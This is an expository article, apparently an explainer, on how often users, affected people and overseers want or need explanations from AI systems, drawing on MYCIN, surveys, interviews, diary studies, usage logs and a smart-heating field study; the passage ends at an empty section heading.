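# Demand for explanations among users and overseers of AI systems

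## What it means to want an explanation from an AI system

An explanation of an AI system's output is any account of why the system gave that output. It may be a line under a film suggestion, a list of factors in a letter refusing a loan, the web pages a chatbot cites, or the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop ways to produce such accounts, often assuming that people want them. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, question that assumption and ask when people look for an explanation at all. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as wanting one.

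### Saying, asking, using and needing

Librarians ran into the same difficulty half a century ago. Line (1974), in *Draft definitions*, complained that studies of what library users "need" had in fact measured what they used or demanded, and tried to give each word its own meaning. For AI systems there are four things to keep apart:

- Stated demand is how often people say they want an explanation when a researcher asks.
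- An explanation request is an act by which someone asks for an explanation or opens one, such as typing "why?" or clicking a link.
- Use is what the person does with an explanation once it is in front of them: whether they read it, and whether it changes their next step.
- An explanation need is a case in which an explanation would improve what the person decides or does, whether or not they ask for it.

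The definition of need is stricter than the one common in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system has to do. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) gives the common definition, in which a need arises whenever someone with a stake in the software wants something about it explained. Under that definition, people need an explanation exactly when they want one, but anyone deciding which explanations to provide has to be able to distinguish needing from wanting.

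The way researchers ask about explanations can easily inflate stated demand. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), people tend to accept when a researcher offers them a particular explanation, because accepting seems to have no downside. Their acceptance is weak evidence that they would later interrupt what they were doing to open one. Open questions avoid this problem but introduce a different bias, since people have to imagine which explanations they might have wanted. Not everyone says they want explanations, either. In a survey on AI recommender systems, *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a median rating of 4 for explanations that fit the context, which it calls slightly positive, but answers went as low as 1.

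People can ask for more explanations than they need, or fewer. Beretta and Rinzivillo imagine someone who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the prediction will help to reverse it, although the outcome depends on things outside their control. They also imagine someone who has worked with an assistant for weeks, assumes they know how it "thinks", skips every explanation, and cannot make sense of the system when it does something unexpected. Both cases are hypothetical illustrations from a position paper. But if such people exist, a count of requests will overstate the need for explanations among the first group and miss it among the second.

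Use does not always coincide with any of these. A refused borrower may read a letter she never asked for, notice that the lender has her income wrong, and get it corrected. Another person may skim an explanation and carry on as before. Use can also do harm when a fluent explanation persuades someone to accept a wrong output, which is called overreliance. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an explanation, the information a system provides, from an interpretation, the understanding a person gains from it. A click log can show that someone opened an explanation, but not that they understood it.

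### Four people around a system

The first example is a film recommender. Its user, meaning a person who uses a system for their own purposes, may wonder why a thriller is at the top of the list. Ten minutes of watching will show whether the suggestion was any good. An explanation might save the user those ten minutes, or reveal that a nephew's cartoons are in the viewing history, but little else depends on it.

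Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applicants by how likely they are to default. Each applicant is an affected person, meaning someone the system helps make a decision about. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that affected people want explanations so they can contest the result or seek recourse. An applicant can contest the result by showing that the lender got something wrong, or seek recourse by changing something, such as paying down a debt, so that the next application succeeds.

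Disputing a loan refusal takes different information from planning a successful application, and US law does more to help applicants with the first. A lender must disclose its principal reasons for a refusal but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, which adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. An applicant might therefore learn that her time in her current job weighed against her, but not how much longer she would have to stay. She can dispute the fact if it is wrong, but she can hardly plan around it. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors.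 Lenders have a reason not to tell applicants everything they would need to plan, because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, an applicant who understands the score very well may be able to game it.

The loan officer is an overseer, a person who must approve, correct or stop a system's individual outputs or actions. An explanation could show the officer that a low score rests on a debt the applicant has already repaid, and the officer could then override the score, but only if they have the authority to do so. In the loan case that Tomsett and colleagues describe, senior staff set the logic of the decision and the employee at the desk only communicates the result. That employee can pass on an explanation but makes no decision that it could improve.

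An outside auditor examines the whole system and reports on it to others. The reasons for a decision about one applicant are of little use for this. The auditor wants to know whether the model treats some groups of applicants worse than others, and which data lead it to do so. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending. A proxy is a neutral-looking record that stands in for something the lender may not consider, such as race. Finding one requires comparing a great many decisions.

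The law then determines what the auditor can do with the finding. In April 2026 the CFPB removed liability for unequal effects alone from its main rule on credit discrimination, but kept it for proxies that a lender designs or applies with the intention of favouring or harming a group, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. To show a breach of the revised rule, an auditor would need evidence of why the lender chose its data, which an explanation of a score does not contain.

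A single explanation is unlikely to suit everyone who uses or oversees an AI system. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues that auditors' and regulators' demand for formality and accountability may conflict with the simplicity that end users look for. The same person can also be a user in one situation and an overseer in another. Someone who asks an assistant to suggest flights is a user. If the assistant must get their permission before booking each flight, they are also an overseer, and approving a mistaken booking costs money.

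### What an explanation looks like, and how it arrives

The most common form of explanation is a stated reason, such as "because you watched" a certain series or the factors listed in a refusal letter. Chatbots and AI search tools often cite sources instead. A citation lets the reader check a claim against something outside the system, which is often more useful than knowing how the system arrived at it. However, it does not necessarily show how the system arrived at the claim, because a page can support a claim without having led the system to make it. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards its answer, or a summary of that text. It can run to pages, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

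The remaining form is a document about the whole system, including its purpose, training data and known errors. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on such documents. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires technical documentation, record keeping and enough transparency for the organisation deploying the system to interpret its output, according to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025). Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness fall into that class, and the rules for them apply from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Researchers call an account of one output "local" and an account of the model's overall behaviour "global". One person can want both, so the two kinds don't divide neatly between overseers and auditors. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*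 gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system while learning to use it, and the reasoning about one patient when treating that patient.

Any of these forms can be automatic, appearing with every output, or on request, appearing only when someone asks or clicks. The US credit rule, as published by the CFPB, allows both. A lender may send its specific reasons with the refusal or tell applicants that they have 60 days to request them. Suppose two lenders make the same decisions, but one sends reasons automatically and the other only on request. The first has no requests to count, although every refused applicant receives an explanation. The second can count requests, but the total depends on people's willingness to write in and ask as well as their wish for reasons. Neither lender could tell from its records how many applicants had a use for the reasons.

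### MYCIN, and the doctors who wanted reasons

The belief that AI systems must explain themselves is older than current AI, and much of it goes back to MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, recalls that Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command that displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that showing physicians the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions. In 1973 Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued in an essay that experts could use and improve such a program directly only if it could explain its actions. The need seemed "immediately intuitive" to the Stanford group, and explanation became a major part of their research.

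MYCIN's knowledge consisted of if-then rules the team had acquired from medical experts, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that could conclude an identity, treated the conditions of those rules as new goals, and prompted the physician for any facts it needed. It also kept a record of every goal and rule it had tried. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how this record made the explanations possible.

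In a sample consultation with MYCIN, question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. It lists the conditions already established (a gram-negative stain, a rod shape, and an ability to grow with or without oxygen) and the one still open, which is that the infection was not acquired in hospital. If that condition also holds, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY shows the higher-level goal, which is to identify the organism. The physician can also type HOW to see how the program established a condition. For the oxygen condition, it cites the rule it used. For the stain, it replies that the physician supplied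 that fact in answer to question 11.

These explanations came from the same rules and record that produced the advice, so they described the program's steps accurately. They could still fail to tell a reader why the advice made sense. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a rule that recommends two drugs together without mentioning that the drugs reinforce each other, which is the reason for combining them.

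For years, MYCIN's developers could not say whether explanations mattered to physicians. Physicians never used the system routinely with patients, and in another chapter, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the project's members admitted that without controlled studies in a clinic, they had relied on their intuitions and asked others to believe them. They surveyed physicians in 1980, and Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reports the results. Respondents rated the importance of 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, with a mean of 1.42, followed by being available at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, so on average the physicians rated it unimportant.

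The retrospective gives the sample as 200 physicians, but the survey reports 146, plus 29 people who were not physicians. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing, and the other 61 responded to a mailing sent to 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors. The sample was local and partly self-selected, though the two groups did not differ significantly in specialty or computing experience. The survey's wording matters more than its sample, because a physician can sincerely agree that systems "should be able to explain" their decisions while expecting to ask for an explanation only rarely.

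In MYCIN, a plain WHY usually returned a single rule. To get a summary of several steps, users had to type a number after the command to set the level of detail, and Wallis and Shortliffe remark in a footnote that the feature was "seldom used" for this reason. The remark is weak evidence, because they give no counts and MYCIN's users were not the physicians in the survey. Still, it fits poorly with the survey. The physicians ranked a system that takes little effort to learn or use only ninth of the 15 items, at 0.35, while the developers thought that typing one extra number was enough to put people off. People who say they want explanations and then do not ask for them may have overstated the wish, or asking may be too much trouble even when an explanation would have helped.

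## Measuring how much people want explanations

A team trying to settle the question MYCIN's developers left open would probably start with another survey, because surveys are cheap. It would probably then move on to more expensive methods that make it harder for people to say yes without meaning it.

### Surveys and the "why-not mentality"

Surveys measure how much people say they want explanations. For *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability* (2021), Weber, Hußmann and Eiband looked for an existing scale and found none, so they wrote 30 questionnaire items, cut them to 15 and analysed a first sample of 50 responses. Seven items formed a group about the demand for explanations, including "The system should justify its decisions and its output". The researchers kept those seven and surveyed 212 people, who answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

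The average was 3.6 for AI systems that the respondents already used, such as search engines and online shops, and 4.3 for systems not yet in wide use, such as autonomous driving and predictive policing. The average for ordinary software, such as email and office programs, did not differ significantly from that for the AI systems already in use. So the scale at least partly measures a wish to have software explained, whether or not it uses AI. The respondents were young (just under 25 on average) and connected to a single university.

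None of the seven questions mentions the time it takes to read an explanation, so agreeing with them costs nothing.

In *Developing Personas for Explainability Requirements by Means of a User Study*, Puglisi (2023) asked 70 people whether they needed an explanation in each of six situations. Between 45 and 64 people said yes in each situation. The lowest figure, 45, was for recommended content such as YouTube videos. But 61 of the 70 also said they already knew why they were getting their recommendations, so at least 36 people asked for an explanation of something they said they knew. Only five of the 45 picked the strongest answer on the scale. One person said yes, then admitted in an interview to not caring that much.

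*Identifying Explanation Needs* credits Droste and colleagues with the term "why-not mentality" for the habit of accepting any explanation that seems to have no downside. The 36 people's answers don't prove that they had this habit, though, because someone can know that recommendations come from their viewing history and still want to know which video led to the cartoons. Puglisi suspected that respondents wanted explanations to control what they saw. A yes/no question can't separate these people from those who were just being agreeable, so this kind of survey most likely overestimates demand by an unknown amount.

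### Open questions, in interviews and groups

The obvious remedy is to stop offering explanations and ask people what has puzzled them. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, had 84 people name the three programs they had used most recently, and then asked what had frustrated or confused them and what else they would like to know. The researchers read the answers for explanation needs, including implicit ones, such as a remark that some functions are "not immediately obvious". They found 315 and sorted them into a taxonomy of five categories:

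| Category | Share of the 315 needs | A typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 50.5% | How to set up a filter that sorts email into folders |
| System behaviour | 30.2% | Why a shared calendar's events won't open |
| Domain knowledge | 8.6% | What a setting's technical name means |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | Which personal data the program stores |
| User interface | 3.5% | Why buttons moved after an update |

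Half of these needs are requests for help with operating a program. If an explanation is an account of why a system gave an output, most of the 315 don't qualify. The subcategory closest to what XAI researchers work on, explanations of an algorithm and its output, had 15 cases, or 4.8%. That figure shouldn't be applied to AI assistants, because the programs people named were mostly messengers, email, office software and the like. But a total count of "explanation needs" is hard to interpret without knowing how many are questions about how to operate a program.

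Open-ended questions are also biased, because people may report needs they never had or overlook ones they had. *Identifying Explanation Needs* calls this hypothetical bias, a term from experimental economics for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. In *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, Deters, Droste and Schneider consider it unreasonable to ask people where they will need explanations in software that doesn't exist yet, because they would have to predict where they will get stuck.

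The two biases work in opposite directions. People can easily picture a concrete offer, but they accept it too readily. An open question makes reflexive answers less likely, but people may struggle to answer it at all. Hypothetical bias can in principle raise or lower a count. The downward effect is probably stronger when people describe software they know, since they can report only the difficulties that come to mind. Droste and colleagues asked about the last three programs someone used, which at least gives people something to remember rather than imagine.

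How much the format matters became clearer when Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, tried three formats on one program, the personnel software of a large German IT consulting company. Before anyone saw a list of categories, the results looked like this:

| Format | People | Different needs found | Per person | Per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 9 | 96 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
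| Focus group | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Online survey | 188 | 327 | 1.7 | 9.2 |

The interviews produced six times as many needs per person as the survey, even though everyone was talking about the same software. Some of the gap may come from counting only distinct needs, since 188 people repeat each other more than nine do. But repetition accounted for only about a fifth of the survey's answers. An interviewer waits for the next item, and people tend to supply one. This helps uncover needs but makes interviews a poor way to estimate how many people feel them. The person-hours include the respondents' time, so a team that pays only for its own hours will find the survey much cheaper than the table suggests.

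Focus groups did worst, perhaps because six people share the talking time and settle on common complaints. This explanation is a guess, since the study had only two groups and the table includes only one of them. The small overlap between formats is more worrying for anyone who plans to use just one. Only about a quarter of the needs from the interviews also turned up in the survey.

Klünder also varied when people saw the taxonomy of Droste and colleagues. Nine interviewees who talked freely first and then saw the list named an average of 14.8 different needs in total, compared with 11.7 for nine others who had the list from the start. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a guideline for requirements engineers, therefore recommends asking openly first and introducing the categories later. That seems right for finding needs, but it may overstate demand, because a list of possible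 explanations also offers them to people, and some of the later needs could reflect the why-not mentality again. A team can guard against this by recording which needs came up before people saw the list.

A diary study records people's wishes for explanations closer to the moment of use. Participants spend days or weeks noting each time they want an explanation during their ordinary work. Forgotten entries lower the count, but keeping a diary may raise it by making people notice wishes they would otherwise have missed. Weber and colleagues report that in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, a diary study by Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), people wanted explanations in about 7% of instances. This doesn't contradict the 3.6 out of 5, because 7% is a share of occasions and 3.6 is an average strength of agreement.

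### Recording what people do

Usage records show how often people request explanations, and the records take almost no extra work to collect once the software logs clicks. They mostly underestimate the need for explanations, because people can't open an explanation that the designers didn't provide and won't open one behind an icon they never noticed.

In *Explanations on Demand*, Deters, Droste and colleagues (2023) put an explainer into a program and tracked which explanations participants opened. The explainer was available at every point and covered various aspects of the system. Unlike survey respondents, participants had to make an effort and interrupt their task to get an explanation, and they didn't have to imagine whether they would want one. This is about the cleanest way to count requests, although people in a study may click out of curiosity, and a request doesn't show that the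 explanation helped.

This approach requires someone to write every explanation in advance, including those that nobody will open. A program with 300 buttons, fields and messages, each with three explanations, would need 900 texts, and an update could make many of them wrong. A language model could now draft them, but someone would still have to check that they were true. The approach suits a prototype or one part of a product better than a whole system.

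For software that has no explanations to click on, *Identifying Explanation Needs* looks for other traces. Its 66 participants recalled moments when they had needed an explanation, and described what they had done and felt. The researchers distilled the answers into a catalogue of signs:

- 17 signs in user behaviour, such as going back and forth between screens, cancelling an action or repeating it
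- 8 system events, such as a crash, a long loading time or the first use of a function
- 14 emotions or physical reactions, with annoyance the most common emotion

The most frequent behavioural sign was going back and forth, with 44 mentions. Participants described something that software could have detected for more than 80% of the needs about interaction, but for only one in eleven of the needs about privacy and security. A person who wonders where their data goes may do nothing that shows up in a log.

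The study covered only moments when people needed an explanation, so it doesn't show how often they do the same things for other reasons. Suppose that people need an explanation in 5% of moments, and that they go back and forth in 30% of those moments (roughly what participants reported for interaction needs) and in 10% of all others. Out of 1,000 moments, 50 would involve a need, and people would go back and forth in 15 of those and in 95 of the other 950. The software would flag all 110, but only 15 of them, or about 14%, would involve a need. The 5% and the 10% are invented, and someone would have to measure the real rates before using the signs to estimate demand. The researchers also describe the catalogue as not yet validated.

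Bodily signs are further from being usable. In *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, nine people worked in Excel while wearing a watch that measured skin conductance, which rises with stress, and blood volume pulse. Three of the tasks were designed to provoke a need for explanation. Of the 19 peaks in skin conductance, 13 coincided with a need, but most of the needs the researchers had seen in the screen recordings had no matching peak. Blood volume pulse detected more needs but gave a false alarm in 73% of cases.

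One of the Excel tasks was to create a pivot table, a kind of summary table, and the researchers deliberately left the term unexplained. In the recordings, none of the nine people showed any sign of needing an explanation. They may not have needed to know what a pivot table was to follow the steps, or they may have wondered but not paused long enough for it to show on video.

### Experiments and prices

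None of these methods shows whether an explanation would have improved anything. That requires a controlled experiment that randomly assigns who sees one. For example, a team might give half of a group of loan officers an explanation with each score, include some scores it knows are wrong, and count how many wrong scores each half overrides. The team also has to count the correct scores they override, because otherwise an explanation that only makes officers suspicious will look like a success. These experiments are expensive because they need cases with known answers and enough people to judge them.

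An experiment that shows participants an explanation tends to overstate the benefit in daily use, because participants read what the experimenter puts in front of them. Suppose reading the explanation helps officers catch 20 more errors in every 100 wrong scores, but at work they would open it for only 5% of those scores. Offering it on request would then catch about one more error in 100, assuming they don't open it mainly in the cases where it helps. A team can measure the benefit of offering explanations directly by randomly choosing who is offered one and letting them decide whether to open it. The difference between the two experiments shows how much of the benefit is lost because people don't ask.

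An experimenter can also ask what people would pay. If the money is imaginary, the answers are subject to hypothetical bias. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which is standard in economics, avoids this by using real money. Each participant gets, say, €2 and names the highest price they would pay to see an explanation. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the participant's figure, they pay the drawn price and see the explanation. Otherwise, they keep the money and don't see it. The participant's figure determines whether they buy but not the price, so they gain nothing by naming a figure above or below what the explanation is worth to them.

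This method handles the why-not mentality fairly well, because saying yes now costs money. But it requires real money and careful instructions, and participants who misunderstand the rules will give meaningless figures. The price people are willing to pay also reflects what they expect from an explanation before they have seen it. Beretta and Rinzivillo's imagined user, who keeps asking why a forecast is bad in the hope of changing it, would presumably pay a lot for explanations that don't improve the outcome.

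### One set of requests, three rates

Even a team with perfect records has to choose a denominator when it calculates how often people ask for explanations. For example, a hypothetical writing assistant has 1,000 users, each of whom has 20 sessions in a month and gets ten outputs per session. Every output has a "why?" link, and users click these links 2,000 times that month, never twice on the same output.

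| Divided by | Total | With at least one request | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Sessions | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% |
| People | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Users of this assistant request explanations 1% of the time, but almost a third of them have requested one. The 1% figure is the one to use for estimating how many explanations the system will have to produce. The share of users matters more for deciding whether to remove the link, since 300 people would notice.

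Comparing the rates also shows how evenly the requests are spread across people. If every output had the same independent 1% chance of prompting a click, the share of people with at least one click in 200 outputs would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The actual share is 30%, so the clicks must be concentrated among fewer people. If 20 enthusiasts made half of the clicks, excluding them would lower the rate per output from 1% to about 0.5%, but the rate per person only from 30% to 29%. The share of people who have ever clicked can only rise over time, so a yearly figure for one product isn't comparable with a weekly figure for another.

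Klünder's survey also can't show how many people want explanations, because its analysis excluded people who said they had no needs. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished. Klünder then removed nonsense answers and answers such as "I have no needs", which left 188. That makes sense for a study meant to collect needs, but the people with at least one need are 100% of those in the analysis, about 68% of those who finished and 21% of those who started. Many dropped out around the point where the survey introduced explainability, and it is unknown whether they had no needs or no time.

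### A procedure for measuring demand

With a modest budget, a team could proceed roughly as follows.

1. Decide what the figure is for, and write down what counts as an explanation. Keep questions about how to operate the software in a separate count.
2. Interview around ten people about their last few sessions. Ask what puzzled them before showing any examples or categories, and mark every need that comes up only afterwards.
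3. Put working explanations on request in the places the interviews point to. Log how often the link was visible as well as how often people clicked it.
4. Run this for long enough that the novelty wears off, and report requests per output, per session and per person for the same period. Keep the people who never clicked in the total.
5. Take a sample of outputs with known right answers, some with a request and some without, and test whether seeing the explanation changes what people decide.

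Teams will be most tempted to skip the last step, but without it they will have measured requests for explanations and learned little about the need for them.

Some results should make a team doubt its figures. If nearly everyone says yes to every explanation on a list, including explanations of things they already understand, they are probably being polite. If a rate halves when the team leaves out a handful of heavy users, it describes those users rather than users as a whole. If people click often in the first week and then almost stop, they may have been merely curious, or they may have learned what they wanted to know, and a few interviews should show which. A count of zero is as suspect as a high one, because it can mean that nobody needed an explanation or, as may have happened with the pivot table, that the need left no trace the researchers could see.

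## Interview and diary evidence on recommenders and everyday software

The 7% figure in *Are Explanations Always Important?* comes from people who recorded their wishes for explanations during ordinary use, which makes it rarer and more useful than a survey average. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon studied "low-cost" intelligent systems already in public use. These programs adapt to the person using them, and a bad suggestion does little harm. For example, if Google suggests the wrong ending for a search query, the person can just keep typing.

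*Are Explanations Always Important?* reports on interviews with 21 people, followed by a two-week diary study with another 14. The interviewees could often understand a system without an explanation, and they tended to expect viewing one to take more effort than it was worth. The diaries confirmed both findings in daily use, and participants indicated in only 7% of entries that they wanted an explanation.

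Both findings are plausible. Someone who has watched four thrillers can guess why a fifth is at the top of the list, and most of Puglisi's survey respondents said they already knew why they got their recommendations. But people can be wrong about this, like the overconfident user Beretta and Rinzivillo imagined. The other finding depends on what people expect from explanations. Someone who has seen only useless explanations will expect little from the next one, even if it would have helped. The 7% therefore measures people's desire for explanations rather than their need for them.

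### How far to trust the 7%

Because the diary entries came from only 14 people, the 7% figure is less certain than the number of entries suggests. If each person wrote 20 entries, about 20 of the 280 would contain a wish for an explanation. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way if the entries were independent, but entries by the same person tend to be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's entries, the 280 entries contain about as much information as 58 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 6.5 points. The true rate could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 14%. The 20 entries per person and the 0.2 correlation are invented, but any realistic values would also widen the margin. The result therefore supports the conclusion that people seldom wished for an explanation, but it is too uncertain to put the rate at 7%.

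The rate also depends on what makes people write an entry. If they mostly write when a system does something noticeable, they leave out hundreds of suggestions they accepted or ignored without a thought, and the rate per suggestion is below 7%.

The figure may also be out of date, because recommenders now choose much more of what people see than they did in 2012. This could move the figure in either direction. A person who scrolls past 300 recommended videos a day will probably want an explanation for a smaller share of them than someone who saw ten suggestions, even if the first person is more curious overall. But a system that draws on data from other websites can produce suggestions that people can't trace to anything they did, which could raise the share. The stakes were also low, so the result doesn't show how often someone refused a loan wants reasons.

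In *Understanding the Utility of Rationale in a Mixed-Initiative System for GUI Customization* (2007), Bunt, McGrenere and Conati tested a program that suggested changes to a user's menus and toolbars, with and without its reasons. Many users wanted the reasons, which increased their trust and made the program easier to understand and predict, though not everyone wanted or needed them. These findings don't contradict Bunt's later study, because people evaluating a program have a reason to care how it works, whereas people using search suggestions are trying to find something else.

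### A heating app that explained itself

McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied explanations in people's homes in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*. They built Squid, a web app that controls a radiator and imitates the learning feature of commercial smart thermostats. Eighteen people in ten English households used it for seven weeks in early 2023.

Squid lowers the temperature when energy is expensive, using prices that change every half hour. It learns how far to lower it from the user's own adjustments. Each time someone changes the temperature, Squid uses their choice and the current price to adjust a straight line. Two numbers define the line: the temperature the person would choose if energy were free, and the number of degrees they would give up for each extra penny. These start at 22 °C and 0.245 degrees, so at a price of 20p Squid aims for 22 − 0.245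 × 20 = 17.1 °C. If the user keeps turning the radiator up at that price, the line shifts and Squid aims higher next time. The method is Bayesian linear regression, which also tracks how uncertain the two numbers are and is among the simplest learning methods to explain.

The fullest explanation was an overlay with four interactive charts showing the user's past choices, the two learned numbers, the line and the temperatures Squid planned as a result. Each household had a 30-minute training session that covered the charts and then received four one-minute videos by email. After the first phase, which lasted three weeks for most households, participants ranked six features from 6 (most used) to 1 (least used).

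| Feature | What it was for | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Quick access panel | Changing the temperature or mode | 6.00 |
| Schedule page | Editing the heating schedule | 4.08 |
| Profiles page | Viewing and resetting learned preferences | 3.15 |
| Timeslot overlay | Viewing prices and planned temperatures | 2.31 |
| Notifications page | Reading a log of changes | 2.15 |
| Explanation overlay | Exploring the model in four charts | 1.46 |

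The explanation overlay ranked last, even after training. The ranking relies on people's memories because the researchers accidentally contaminated their records of page visits. It also reflects the app's layout. McAreavey and colleagues observe that features ranked higher when they were prominent or let people change something. The overlay had no controls, and users could reach it only through a link on the profiles page.

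Two of the four charts also had near-copies elsewhere in the app. A simpler version of the chart of the learned line appeared on the profiles page, where most users liked it and understood what it was meant to show, though nobody noticed that it was the same chart. These users were getting an explanation on a page they also visited to reset their preferences. They avoided a separate trip to a more detailed explanation, so the overlay's low rank is weak evidence that they had no interest in explanations.

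Still, the reasons people gave in interviews sound much like those from 2012. Two participants thought understanding the overlay would take more effort than it was worth. A civil engineer liked AI because it made life easier, and thought "four graphs for a radiator" were too much. Another participant didn't think he wanted to know how the algorithm worked as long as he was comfortable. One man complained that information was pointless unless it led to an action, but made an exception for the chart of planned temperatures because he would feel those in the room.

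Although participants neglected the overlay, they seem to have known what Squid was doing. The researchers found nobody with a wrong idea of what it learned. In an earlier field study of a similar thermostat, SmartThermo, several users thought it was learning what temperatures they liked at different times of day, when it was learning how they responded to prices. But Squid's users had half an hour of training, in which a researcher explained the app in their homes, so the finding doesn't show that people can understand a system without explanations. There was also no particular evidence that they understood how the model changed after each new choice.

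### When the radiator went cold

In the second phase, the researchers attacked the system six times per household by feeding Squid false temperature choices or false energy prices, which made it turn the heating down. Participants knew that attacks would come, but not when.

Once the attacks began, people looked for reasons. The notifications page, second from last in ordinary use, became the most common place to diagnose an attack, according to McAreavey and colleagues. Two participants had said before the attacks that they would open the log if something went wrong. Resetting a learned profile was the main remedy for false temperature choices, and the average number of resets per household rose from 0.7 in the first phase to 6.1 in the second.

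People would probably investigate less on their own than they did during the attacks, because the researchers had just shown them how to find an attack in the log and paid each household £10 in vouchers for every one it diagnosed. Even so, people often looked only for a change they hadn't made themselves, without considering the messages about it. They wanted to know whether something was wrong, and they didn't need to know how the model had reacted to find that out.

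The participants had a working explanation for seven weeks and mostly did not use it, yet at the end of the study they still said they wanted to understand the AI systems that affect them. The researchers conclude that the XAI field may overestimate how willing or able lay users are to engage with its tools. If anything, this group should have been more willing than most. Nine of the ten households were recruited through personal networks, all but one of the participants had been through higher education, and all described themselves as confident with technology.

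### People who would rather not have one

*Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective* (Wang, Anyi, et al., 2025) similarly finds, for everyday AI applications more generally, that people do not naturally accept explanations in their daily lives. It also discusses how designers can support people who choose not to use explanations, and what else might help people deal with ambiguity in AI systems. The finding agrees with the complaints about Squid's charts, but it is not a rate, so it can't serve as a second estimate of the 7%.

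The finding is sometimes reported with a sample of 87 people, as in a news item from AI-ALOE, a US research institute for AI in adult education, but that item combines two papers. The 87 people took part in a separate study, *"Good" XAI Design* (Wang, Liu and Goel, 2025), which examined the properties that researchers recommend for explanations. Participants valued comprehensibility most. Contrastivity, which means showing why a system chose one thing rather than another, may have had a negative effect overall, although researchers often advocate it. A preference for comprehensible explanations doesn't show that people would open them, but it suggests that some of the reluctance in daily life is a reaction to explanations that are hard to read, as the charts of Squid's uncertainty were for most of its users.

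### What Facebook users ask for

By contrast, the 30 Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2025) wanted to know why the site showed them what it did. All of them spent at least two hours a day on Facebook, most were students, and none was older than 40. The paper appeared in August 2025 but cites web pages accessed in November 2022, so the interviews are probably older than the publication date suggests.

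People most wanted explanations when they saw something unfamiliar. One participant had watched a slightly adult video and was embarrassed to keep getting more of them. Another understood why Facebook showed him products he had searched for there, but not how it could show him things he had only thought about or discussed with a friend. Others feared that the company was stealing or trading their data. The finding that people can often understand a system without explanations fits these cases badly, because an advert that seems to come from a private conversation is harder to make sense of than a film list drawn from someone's viewing history.

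Participants wanted explanations to be short and free of technical terms. One suggested that Facebook could explain in a single sentence that it had recommended a group because the user already belonged to a similar one with eight of the same members. Participants disagreed about when explanations should appear. One wanted an explanation to appear immediately with every advert, while others preferred to choose whether to see one. Haque and colleagues favour giving users that choice.

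Participants also asked for things other than explanations. One wanted to choose whether to see adverts at all, and another complained that repeated adverts pushed important posts out of sight. Explaining why an advert appeared would not have solved either problem. If a researcher counts such complaints as demand for explanations, the company may build a "why?" button for people who wanted to turn adverts off.

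The why-not mentality could easily have influenced the interview answers too. The researchers described examples from shopping and film sites, asked participants what kind of explanation they would like, and then asked them to imagine having it. Some participants answered that they couldn't say how an explanation would affect them until they had seen one. One predicted that it would suit choosy people like himself and bore everyone else.

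Facebook has a "Why am I seeing this ad?" option in a menu attached to each advert. Yet most of the participants had not experienced the kind of explanation they were asked about, and some social media users don't know that such features exist. Even among those who do know, a low number of clicks per advert would be compatible with strong interest in explanations of the few adverts they find disturbing. Facebook couldn't check this from clicks alone, because it would also need to know which adverts struck people as strange.

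Haque and colleagues propose that users mark recommendations as familiar or unfamiliar, so that the system can offer explanations for the unfamiliar ones. But users would then have to mark every recommendation to save a click on a few. The system could instead predict which items are unfamiliar from how little they resemble anything in the user's history. This would be less work for users, though the predictions would sometimes be wrong.

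### Why people want explanations in interviews and seldom in diaries

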